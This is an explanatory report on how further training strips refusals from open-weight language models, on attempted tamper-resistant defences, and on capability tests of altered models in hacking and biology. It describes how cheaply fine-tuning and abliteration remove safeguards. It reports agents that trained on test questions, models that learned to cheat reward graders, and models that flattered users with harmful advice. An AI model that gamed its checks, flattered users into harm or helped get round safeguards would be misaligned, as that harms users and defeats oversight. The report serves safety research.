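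Yu and colleagues also tested the system on a single base model, removing one part at a time. The full system scored 32.6%. It scored 29.1% without the data instructions and 20.2% without the training instructions, which is lower than the 26.7% the agent scored with no help. The parts evidently depend on one another, or the scores vary a good deal by chance, so these figures don't reliably rank the kinds of expertise by importance. But the overall result shows that people can write down some of an engineer's experience once and pass it to any number of agents.

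*TrainExplorer* (2026) takes the expertise from published research instead. Its planning agent draws up possible approaches from a library of more than 300 papers. Other agents then try them, changing one part of the process at a time to see what helps. Using GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, the system averaged 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for the same model in Claude Code, an ordinary agent scaffold. The best general-purpose agent in the comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 36.2%. One reason may be that ordinary agents tend to stick with their first idea. TrainExplorer changed its training objective or data source between consecutive training runs 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code.

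The table compares agents' results with two alternatives that require no training by the user. One is to show the base model a few worked examples in the prompt, and the other is to download the official version.

| Benchmark | Base model with examples in the prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Trained by TrainExplorer | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 5.1% | 5.0% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
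| School mathematics | 45.0% | 41.0% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 22.6% | 25.5% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| Programming | 31.5% | 24.7% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Function calling | 1.7% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| Health advice | 19.1% | 18.8% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 7.2% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average | 18.1% | 23.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

TrainExplorer keeps the highest-scoring version of a model from its search, so its results may be slightly inflated. Even so, the gap to the official versions has shrunk from about 28 points to 12 in eight months. Tinker's price list already includes GLM-5.3, the successor to the model TrainExplorer used. The test covers only small models and one skill at a time, and matching an official model's full range of skills in a single training run would be much harder.

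### What an automated run costs

Renting an H100 cost $2.50 to $3 an hour in January 2026, according to Rank and colleagues. At that rate, ten hours cost $25 to $30.

The agent's use of its model costs extra. Claude Opus 4.6 costs $600 to $750 per run, which appears to cover all 28 pairings, because the programming example above cost only $4.62. That is $21 to $27 per pairing, for a total of about $46 to $57 including the chip. A cheaper agent reduces the total almost to the price of the chip. GPT-5.2 scored 21.4%, close to Claude's result, and cost under $35 for the whole set, or less than $1.25 per pairing.

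These are prices for one attempt, and attempts vary widely. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on function calling with a standard deviation of about 41 points, so some runs worked very well and others hardly at all. A user might have to pay for several runs to get one good model. A run can also cost several times more, as when Inkling 2 Small spent $426. Even that is far less than a specialist's wages for the weeks the work might once have taken.

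### Skills that remain necessary

PostTrainBench and Eureka's simulated tasks came with a ready-made test of success, but someone with a less common purpose has to build one. Tinker's customers who train against a reward must also write the environment, the program that sets each task and scores the result. In guidance that the website SkillsMP has reposted, Thinking Machines tells coding agents to set up evaluation first and not to start training until they know how they will measure success. Agents can do some of this work, as Inkling 2 Small did when it wrote its own evaluation in the company's demonstration, but a person still has to know whether the evaluation measures the right thing.

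Finding training data can be another obstacle. The agents in PostTrainBench could download public datasets for mathematics, programming and tool use because researchers have worked on these skills for years. A person with an unusual aim may find nothing suitable and have to collect examples or get a stronger model to write them. *TrainExplorer* similarly notes that its planning works less well in fields with little published research.

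A user still has to understand the task to judge the finished model. A careful user would hide some test questions from the agent and also try the model on real work, given how often agents trained on test questions.

None of these experiments tested whether agents would refuse to train a model for a harmful purpose. Rank and colleagues suggest that future work could give agents harmful instructions during training. *TrainExplorer* acknowledges that simpler training could help people build models "optimized for harmful purposes". Its system ran on an open-weight model, so someone with enough hardware could run a similar system without any AI provider monitoring it.

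### When training beats instructing

In March 2026, the average gain from automated training came entirely from function calling. Models trained by Claude Opus 4.6 had a weighted average score of 23.2%, compared with 18.1% for base models given a few examples in the prompt. Function calling scores rose by 74 points and make up 7.5% of the average, so they added about 5.5 points, slightly more than the whole gain. On the other six benchmarks taken together, ten hours of training did no better than putting a few examples in the prompt.

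By November, TrainExplorer's models did better than prompting with examples on all seven. But the official versions, which anyone can download for free, still beat them on six. For most purposes, a user who wants a small general model would do better to download the official one and give it instructions.

An agent that can find data, write a training program and repair its own errors for ten hours is far more capable than the 4-billion-parameter model it produces. If the agent is willing and able to do the user's task, asking it directly is simpler. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the most successful approach in forecasting tournaments had been to give an off-the-shelf model relevant information, without any forecasting training that the writers knew of. The writers then asked whether training could improve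 on this approach.

Training is more useful when a model doesn't reliably follow instructions. A model told never to use the letter "e" will keep using it by mistake, because the rule conflicts with habits that affect almost every word it writes. Training can also make a small model reliable at one narrow job. In an experiment that Thinking Machines describes, ordinary training on examples raised the tool-use accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 42.9% to 63.2%, and a newer method reached 70.6%. Such a model costs little to run, which helps anyone who wants to repeat the same task millions of times or work on their own computer.

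For some tasks, off-the-shelf models are also removing the need for users to train their own. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes an open-weight model that runs on a laptop and resolves 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark.

Cheap training helps least when the goal is an ordinary computer task that a capable agent will already do. It helps more when someone needs a narrow skill at high volume, or wants to avoid a provider's monitoring by running a small model privately. It may matter most when the agent could do the task but refuses, because further training can also remove refusals.

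## How further training removes refusals

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so anyone who can train the model further can get it to answer harmful requests. Researchers showed in 2023 that this takes little money and few examples. They have since learned much about why so little is needed, and have tried, with limited success, to build refusals that survive further training. Refusals can also weaken when someone trains a model for a harmless purpose.

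### A thin layer over what the model knows

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They gave 330 harmful requests to two models trained to refuse. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a version of Google's Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

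These openings largely determine what follows. The researchers also tested the models' base versions, which have had no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made every reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base version, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had already learned from ordinary text that people who apologise and decline don't usually go on to help. A developer can therefore make a model look safe on such a test by teaching it little more than a few opening words.

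When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models often continued it. The rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer. Safety training had greatly changed the models' predictions at the start of a harmful answer, but further in, their predictions were still similar to those of the base versions.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after its first few words. Example refusals don't begin with a paragraph of harmful advice, so they don't show the model how to stop halfway. In reward training, a model that always refuses in its first words never writes the later part of a harmful answer, so it is never penalized for it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the pattern to the training signal that adjusts the weights, which is concentrated on the first tokens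 of a reply and fades for later ones.

The amount of training matters too. Pre-training covers trillions of tokens, whereas safety training uses thousands or millions of examples. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that during further fine-tuning, a model tends to keep what it learned from the larger dataset and lose what it learned from the smaller one, a property the paper calls elasticity. If the paper is right, a little fine-tuning should weaken refusals well before it damages the model's general knowledge.

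Fine-tuning removes refusals quickly. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and tested it during training. Attacks succeeded on 1.5% of the test requests at the start, 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens of the replies changed most. Six updates are far too few to teach a model a new field, so the harmful answers must have drawn on what it already knew.

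Research cited in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses. This is why people can also remove refusals by editing the weights directly, a method often called abliteration.

### The first demonstrations

The ten-example experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than $0.20, comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested the model on 330 requests in 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's rules prohibit, and GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The share of replies rated 5 rose from 1.8% before the training to 88.8% after it. Training on 100 examples raised the share to 91.8%, only 3 percentage points higher than with ten.

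Llama-2-7B-Chat held out slightly longer. Its share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after ten examples and to 80.3% after 50.

None of the test requests appeared in the training examples, yet the models complied with requests of many kinds. In their policy brief for Stanford HAI, the researchers conclude that the training had removed a general guardrail and exposed behaviour the models already had. They also note that OpenAI and Meta spend heavily on safety training, which a customer could undo for well under a dollar. Another set of ten examples contained nothing explicitly harmful but still raised the share of test requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with to 87.3%, which is a problem for providers that rely on screening training data.

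OpenAI ran this training on its own computers and could have stopped it, but Meta could not stop people from training Llama 2, because its weights were public. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest version, which had been the most capable open-weight model when it was released. They used one chip and spent less than $200, including the cost of producing the training examples.

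The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95%, while the modified one refused five. The modified model also stopped refusing most requests to breach copyright, a category absent from its training examples. It did not become measurably less capable. Its score rose from 62% to 63% on a broad test of knowledge and from 82% to 83% on a test of common sense. Lermen and colleagues kept the modified weights, the training examples and the exact method private.

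### A common test for 21 models

The 2023 teams each tested a few models with their own methods and measures of harm, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with roughly 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were copies of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that outside researchers had hardened against tampering.

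The test covers nine kinds of modification. Six train the model on harmful examples, two use harmless fine-tuning, and the ninth leaves the weights unchanged but alters the model's internal activity while it runs. Software tried 40 combinations of settings for each of the 189 pairings of a model with a modification, or 7,560 trials in total. The researchers recorded the most harmful acceptable result from each pairing, because someone who wants to misuse a model can also keep trying until something works.

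StrongREJECT measures harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0. A reply that complies scores more if it is specific and convincing, so a model that agrees to everything but gives vague answers doesn't get a high score. The scorer doesn't test whether the instructions would work, so a convincing answer can still be wrong.

Hossain and colleagues accepted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. They set this limit because heavy training can ruin a model's general abilities. When they dropped the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. That version would agree to help with almost anything, but its help would be much less useful.

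Even with the limit, every model's worst-case score, meaning its highest after any kind of modification, was above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The six kinds of harmful training had similar average scores across models, between 0.76 and 0.84, so a person wouldn't need to find the best one.

These figures measure how harmful a model can become, and the models weren't equally harmful to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone modified it, so it had little resistance for tampering to remove.

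A developer's own post-training had no consistent effect on how well a model resisted tampering. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained versions did slightly better than the base versions. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious modifications, and its base version averaged 0.84 (lower is better). The post-trained Llama models did worse than their base versions, most clearly at the smallest size. After tampering, they refused about as often as the base versions but wrote better answers when they complied.

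Larger models were no safer. Hossain and colleagues ran 30 trials of one kind of harmful training on each of two bigger models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its smaller relative. A second kind of training took Qwen3-32B to 0.88, almost the same as the smaller model. These tests cover only the lower part of the size range, since the largest open-weight models now have trillions of parameters.

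### Attempts to make refusals last

If ordinary refusals are shallow, a developer can try to deepen them. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, to teach it to stop partway. This often made the model harder to trick with clever prompts. They also designed a form of fine-tuning that limits how much the first few tokens of the model's responses can change, which helped refusals survive. But a company can impose that method only on training it runs itself, and someone with a copy of the weights can use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

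Open-weight models need a defence that is already in the weights on the day of release. The best-known attempt is TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It rehearses the attack during training:

1. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusals.
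2. Software simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for several steps, as an attacker would.
3. It measures how much of the safeguard has survived.
4. It adjusts the original model so that the same kind of attack would do less damage, and the cycle repeats with other attacks.

The training minimises a weighted sum of two quantities:

total loss = a × (failure of the safeguard after a simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

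The weights a and b set the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the easiest solution would be a model that produces only noise, which is safe but useless.

Tamirisa and colleagues trained models to resist simulated fine-tuning attacks. For a safeguard that suppresses knowledge related to weapons, they got better results by making the model as uncertain as possible after the attack than by making the attacker's training error as large as possible. They found that maximizing the error disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, where a step is one update to the weights, and the attacker then quickly recovered. When they maximized uncertainty instead, training eventually disrupted the simulated attacks from start to finish. The researchers tested their safeguards against up to 26 attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

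Hossain and colleagues included the published TAR model among their five hardened copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table compares it with the undefended model and with CRL, a method that trains a model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently in its internal activity.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst-case harmfulness after tampering | MMLU-Pro score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
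| Undefended | 0.88 | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | about 18% |

TAR lowered the worst case, but the model lost more than half of its score. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but even with more lenient grading, the same answers scored only 24%. A second automatic scorer rated TAR's safeguard more favorably, with an average harmfulness of 0.41 across the malicious modifications, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. However, both scorers give convincing answers higher harmfulness scores, so a model that has become worse at answering questions in general will look safer. Few developers would release a model this badly weakened when competitors offer undamaged ones.

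The researchers themselves also applied seven defences to each of three models. None withstood the full set of modifications while keeping the model useful. TAR reduced the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, but tampering still produced average harmfulness of at least 0.70.

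Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, with few training steps and only a small share of harmful examples. Only a provider that runs the training itself can keep attacks within those limits. A defence called Booster, which the researchers tuned for this weaker attack, lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against full-strength training, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 with every version of the defences they tuned.

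These results fit a wider pattern. Papers on tamper resistance often report that a safeguard survives thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. Casper and colleagues, in a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that the best safeguards had lasted only several hundred steps when outside researchers tested them. Outsiders can look for attacks the inventors missed, because inventors tend to test a defence against the attacks they designed it to resist.

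Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A good defence can only make this more expensive. Several hundred fine-tuning steps add little to the cost, since fine-tuning a small open-weight model can cost only tens of dollars. Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the pre-training data, so that the model can provide less of it if its refusals are removed.

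### A defence against training by reward

Someone can remove a model's refusals by rewarding harmful answers instead of training it on written examples of them. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, found that four defences designed to resist training on examples gave no protection after at most 50 steps of reward training. Their own defence, TokenBuncher, trains the model to give practically the same refusal every time, because methods such as GRPO teach a model nothing when every attempt gets the same score.

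The defence works by reducing entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each possible token, and the sum runs over all of them. If only two tokens are possible and each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is about 0.69. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06. Feng and colleagues prove that the strength of the training signal can't exceed a constant times the square root of the average entropy, so the ceiling in the second case is less than a third of the ceiling in the first.

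The researchers first trained the model to have low entropy on a collection of harmful requests, but this didn't carry over well to new requests. After an attack, a defended model with 7 billion parameters still gave harmful replies to 42% of the requests in one test, compared with 79% for the undefended model. They then made low entropy the reward in a reinforcement learning run, so that the model trained on a wide variety of its own replies. A separate reward kept its behaviour on harmless requests close to the original.

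The second part of TokenBuncher's defence scrambles very small token probabilities with random noise. Without this noise, a model that is almost certain to refuse still ranks the unlikely tokens that would begin a harmful answer, and an attacker can raise their probabilities together. With the noise added, an attacker who raises these probabilities also amplifies the noise, and the model begins to write gibberish. Normal replies hardly change, because the model almost never picks such tokens.

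Feng and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters against four reward-training algorithms. After the attacks, the undefended models gave harmful replies to between 43% and 86% of requests, depending on the model, algorithm and test, while the defended models did so for no more than 2%. Ordinary ability barely changed. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics fell from 89.4% to 87.6%, and its compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 98.4% to 96.0%.

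The researchers then tried to defeat their own defence. The harmful share stayed below about 3% under most of their adapted attacks. It rose to roughly 14% when the attack used harmful requests unlike those used to build the defence, still far below the undefended model's 45% to 79%.

TokenBuncher defends only against training by reward, so someone who wants to remove refusals can train on examples instead. Feng and colleagues propose combining it with a defence against training on examples, but defences of that kind mostly failed in Hossain and colleagues' tests. The 2% result was reported by TokenBuncher's inventors, and the record of earlier methods under outside testing is another reason to be cautious about it.

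### Losing safeguards by accident

Many people weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned their two models on popular collections of harmless examples, such as everyday questions and instructions with helpful answers. The table shows the share of harmful test requests whose answers received the most harmful rating before and after training. The starting figures differ slightly because each collection had its own standing instructions to the model.

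| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples, for comparison | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| First collection of harmless instructions | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Second collection of harmless instructions | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |
| Harmless questions about pictures | not tested | 0% to 18.8% |

The researchers suggest two causes. A model can forget earlier training when it learns something new, and refusals may be among the first behaviors it loses. Training that rewards helpfulness may also make a model less likely to refuse, because a collection of helpful answers contains many requests and hardly any refusals.

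Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the subjects on which the models' safeguards weakened most. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the original safety training had covered these subjects less thoroughly or because of the pre-training data.

In the researchers' example, a company that adapts a model for a school homework app may assume that the original safeguards still work. To find out that they don't, it would have to test the finished model on harmful requests, which have nothing to do with homework. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helps somewhat. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the first collection in the table raised the harmful share from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 to 1,000 refusal examples added, the share was between 20% and 22%.

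Newer models have the same weakness. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field, ran their own tests, and found that fine-tuning on purely harmless examples can still compromise a model's safety training. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after the malicious kinds. The 0.35 figure overstates the typical accident because the researchers picked the most harmful acceptable result from 40 trials, while a well-meaning user would run only one or two. CRL reduced that figure to 0.26, so although it did almost nothing against deliberate attacks, it may still be worth using if it protects ordinary users from their own mistakes.

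### Narrow training that causes broader harm

Training can also make a model actively harmful. A model sometimes learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly in situations unlike its training, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) describes earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who trained models in real development environments where they could earn rewards by cheating. The models that learned to cheat also did worse on general safety tests and in realistic agent tasks. More varied safety training was one remedy that worked.

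A person who trains an agent with a flawed grader may therefore get one that also behaves worse on other tasks.

Eshuijs and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a model learns to please people by encouraging them to do harmful things. They used GRPO to train 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Another model played the user and rewarded answers the user would find satisfying. Half of the simulated users wanted approval for a bad idea or agreement with their opinions, and the other half were open to honest advice. The researchers measured how much more harmful the trained models were towards the first group.

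The trained model had learned which users it could please with bad advice. In one example, it told an aspiring fashion model who asked about smoking to stay thin that she would be foolish not to try, but it recommended other ways to relax to a cautious new parent who asked about smoking and stress.

The effect of model size depended on the setting. The researchers ranked the models by size and by harmfulness and calculated the correlation, which runs from −1 to +1:

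- In conversations with a life coach, larger models were less harmful, with a correlation of −0.84.
- When users asked a general assistant for advice, larger models were more harmful, with a correlation of +0.81.
- In political discussions, where the harm was telling users what they wanted to hear, the correlation was +0.72.

Further experiments linked the reversal to details of the settings, including whether the model acted as a coach or a general assistant and how it could recognise an easily pleased user. The coaching prompts described such users openly, while in the other two settings the model had to identify them from their writing, which larger models may do better. Eleven fairly small models and three settings are too few to establish a general rule about size, but the results do show that a developer who finds larger models safer in one setting can't assume the same in another.

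The models' scores on most standard safety tests before training didn't predict how harmful the models would become. The exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree, which was a good predictor in the advice setting.

Eshuijs and colleagues also found that a model keeps some protection when it learns only from its own answers. If it rarely gives harmful advice to begin with, training has few chances to reinforce that advice. Training on answers from elsewhere bypasses this protection because it supplies the harmful answers. The protection is also weaker when the reward is for harm itself. In Eshuijs and colleagues' settings, a model could earn a high reward by being kind and helpful, and many of the larger ones did so in the coaching conversations. The undefended models in Feng and colleagues' experiments also learned from their own answers, but only harmful answers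 earned a high reward, and the models soon stopped refusing.

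## What a model can do once its refusals are gone

Removing a model's refusals raises the share of harmful requests it attempts, but its ability determines how many of those attempts succeed. A model that can't do a task will still fail at it after its refusals are removed. Suppose a more capable model attempts 5% of the break-ins a user asks for and succeeds in 60% of its attempts, so it breaks in 3% of the time. If it attempted every one and succeeded at the same rate, it would break in 60% of the time.

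Most tests of models whose refusals have been removed measure whether the model complies and how convincing its answers look. Testing ability means checking whether an attack works or an answer matches what experts know. Such tests show that open-weight models have become far better at hacking since 2025, and a reassuring early study is now out of date. The evidence in biology is older, and it is much harder to tell what a good score means in practice.

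### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Developers who released model weights used to report how often the model refused harmful requests. Those figures describe the model as released, but users can change it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested what an attacker could do with the weights. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they trained a near-final version of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

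The imagined attacker has technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker has far more money than someone who rents a chip for an afternoon. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. That would cost $5 million to $6 million at early-2026 rental prices, so the attacker could spend a sum of the same order on altering the model.

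The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with some adjustment the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to answer questions using a web browser and to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where it trailed human experts most. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or system to retrieve hidden text.

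The table compares the resulting biology model with people with doctorates in relevant fields. An expert at the 80th percentile scores higher than four-fifths of the group.

| Biology test | Expert score | Model after malicious training |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about creating a biological threat | about 20% | above the experts |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' most common answers | between the two |
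| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | below |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | below |

Some of the apparent gain came from removing refusals. The released model scored about 0% on the long written questions because it declined to answer them. The most demanding of the four tests used procedures that had gone wrong, which are closer to what happens in a laboratory. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, then described what would happen if someone made a particular mistake. Even after the extra training, the model did worse than the experts on this test.

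Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that didn't refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The altered gpt-oss scored one percentage point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests, on which the two models scored about the same on average.

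Among open-weight models, the altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but usually by a small margin. On most of the biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 scored close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. The researchers gave these three models no malicious training, so the comparison probably overstates how much capability gpt-oss added.

In hacking, the extra training made almost no difference. The altered model scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level challenges. Neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints, although four of the five were designed to be easy. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. About 74% of the time, the model didn't try to use its browser, and what it found there helped only 4% of the time.

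Most of its failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, had trouble with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Developers work hard to fix these general weaknesses because they also make agents worse at ordinary programming.

An attacker can compensate for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated from the model's repeated attempts that it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many tries might be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system could expose the attacker.

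The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from models people could already download, and OpenAI published the weights. The company was judging its own product, mostly with tests it had chosen, but it invited outside experts to review the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they marked most urgent. The researchers acknowledged that their training data was limited and their scaffold simple, so a determined attacker might do better.

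In the version for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues kept the finding but reworded the conclusion slightly, saying that the "net new harm" from the release was limited. That claim covers only one release, and they had warned in the original paper that a series of releases could each add very little and still bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

Ten months after the gpt-oss study, people could download a model more capable than o3. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

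### A simulated attack on a company network

In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights became public. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports results on two kinds of task.

One test was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which the testers call "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

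An average doesn't show how often a model completes the whole attack. Kimi K3 did so in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. A one-in-ten success rate could still be useful to someone with many possible targets. If the attempts were independent and the true rate were 10%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

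Real networks would usually be harder to attack. The simulation gave the model a foothold inside the network and always contained a route to the end. Nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off security alerts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had told it to and given it initial access. The gpt-oss study used different, smaller simulated networks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but in 2025 none of the models in that study completed any of them.

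The other task, ExploitBench, was to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, or exploit. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and gives credit for each stage a model reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious stage is full code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 didn't reach this stage on any of the flaws, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20.

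Kimi K3 could therefore make substantial progress on many exploits without finishing any. That may matter a lot to an attacker, because an unfinished exploit often gives no access.

The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so these models' scores overstate what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The testers didn't have to do the same for Kimi K3, because its own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting either kind of attack. An attacker doesn't need to fine-tune away a model's refusals if the model rarely refuses the task.

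### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and published the weights after a short delay. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined the model for Anthropic and compared it with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months before GLM-5.3, as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

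*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises Anthropic's scores. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%). A gap of six attempts could easily be due to chance. In the second test, the models had to take control of programs from a collection of open-source projects. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

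These success rates are low, but a person can run the model many times, and each run needs little supervision. In another experiment that Vonk describes, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a private copy of a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

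GLM-5.3 had caught up with a model from five months before, but probably not with the best closed models of its time. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or about five in 41, while the best American models in the July assessment averaged 20 in 41. This comparison is rough because the two teams may have allowed different amounts of time and computing. UK AISI had put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking.

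Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its conclusion supports its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But other testers also found a large improvement in GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues cite a September assessment in which CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular ran it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. No other open-weight model had done as well in Irregular's tests, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code.

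In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. This could be a nuisance for an attacker too, because an agent that ignores instructions may be detected or damage something the attacker wanted intact.

The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether at about $1,200. That is more than the early experiments on small models cost, but very little for an organised criminal group.

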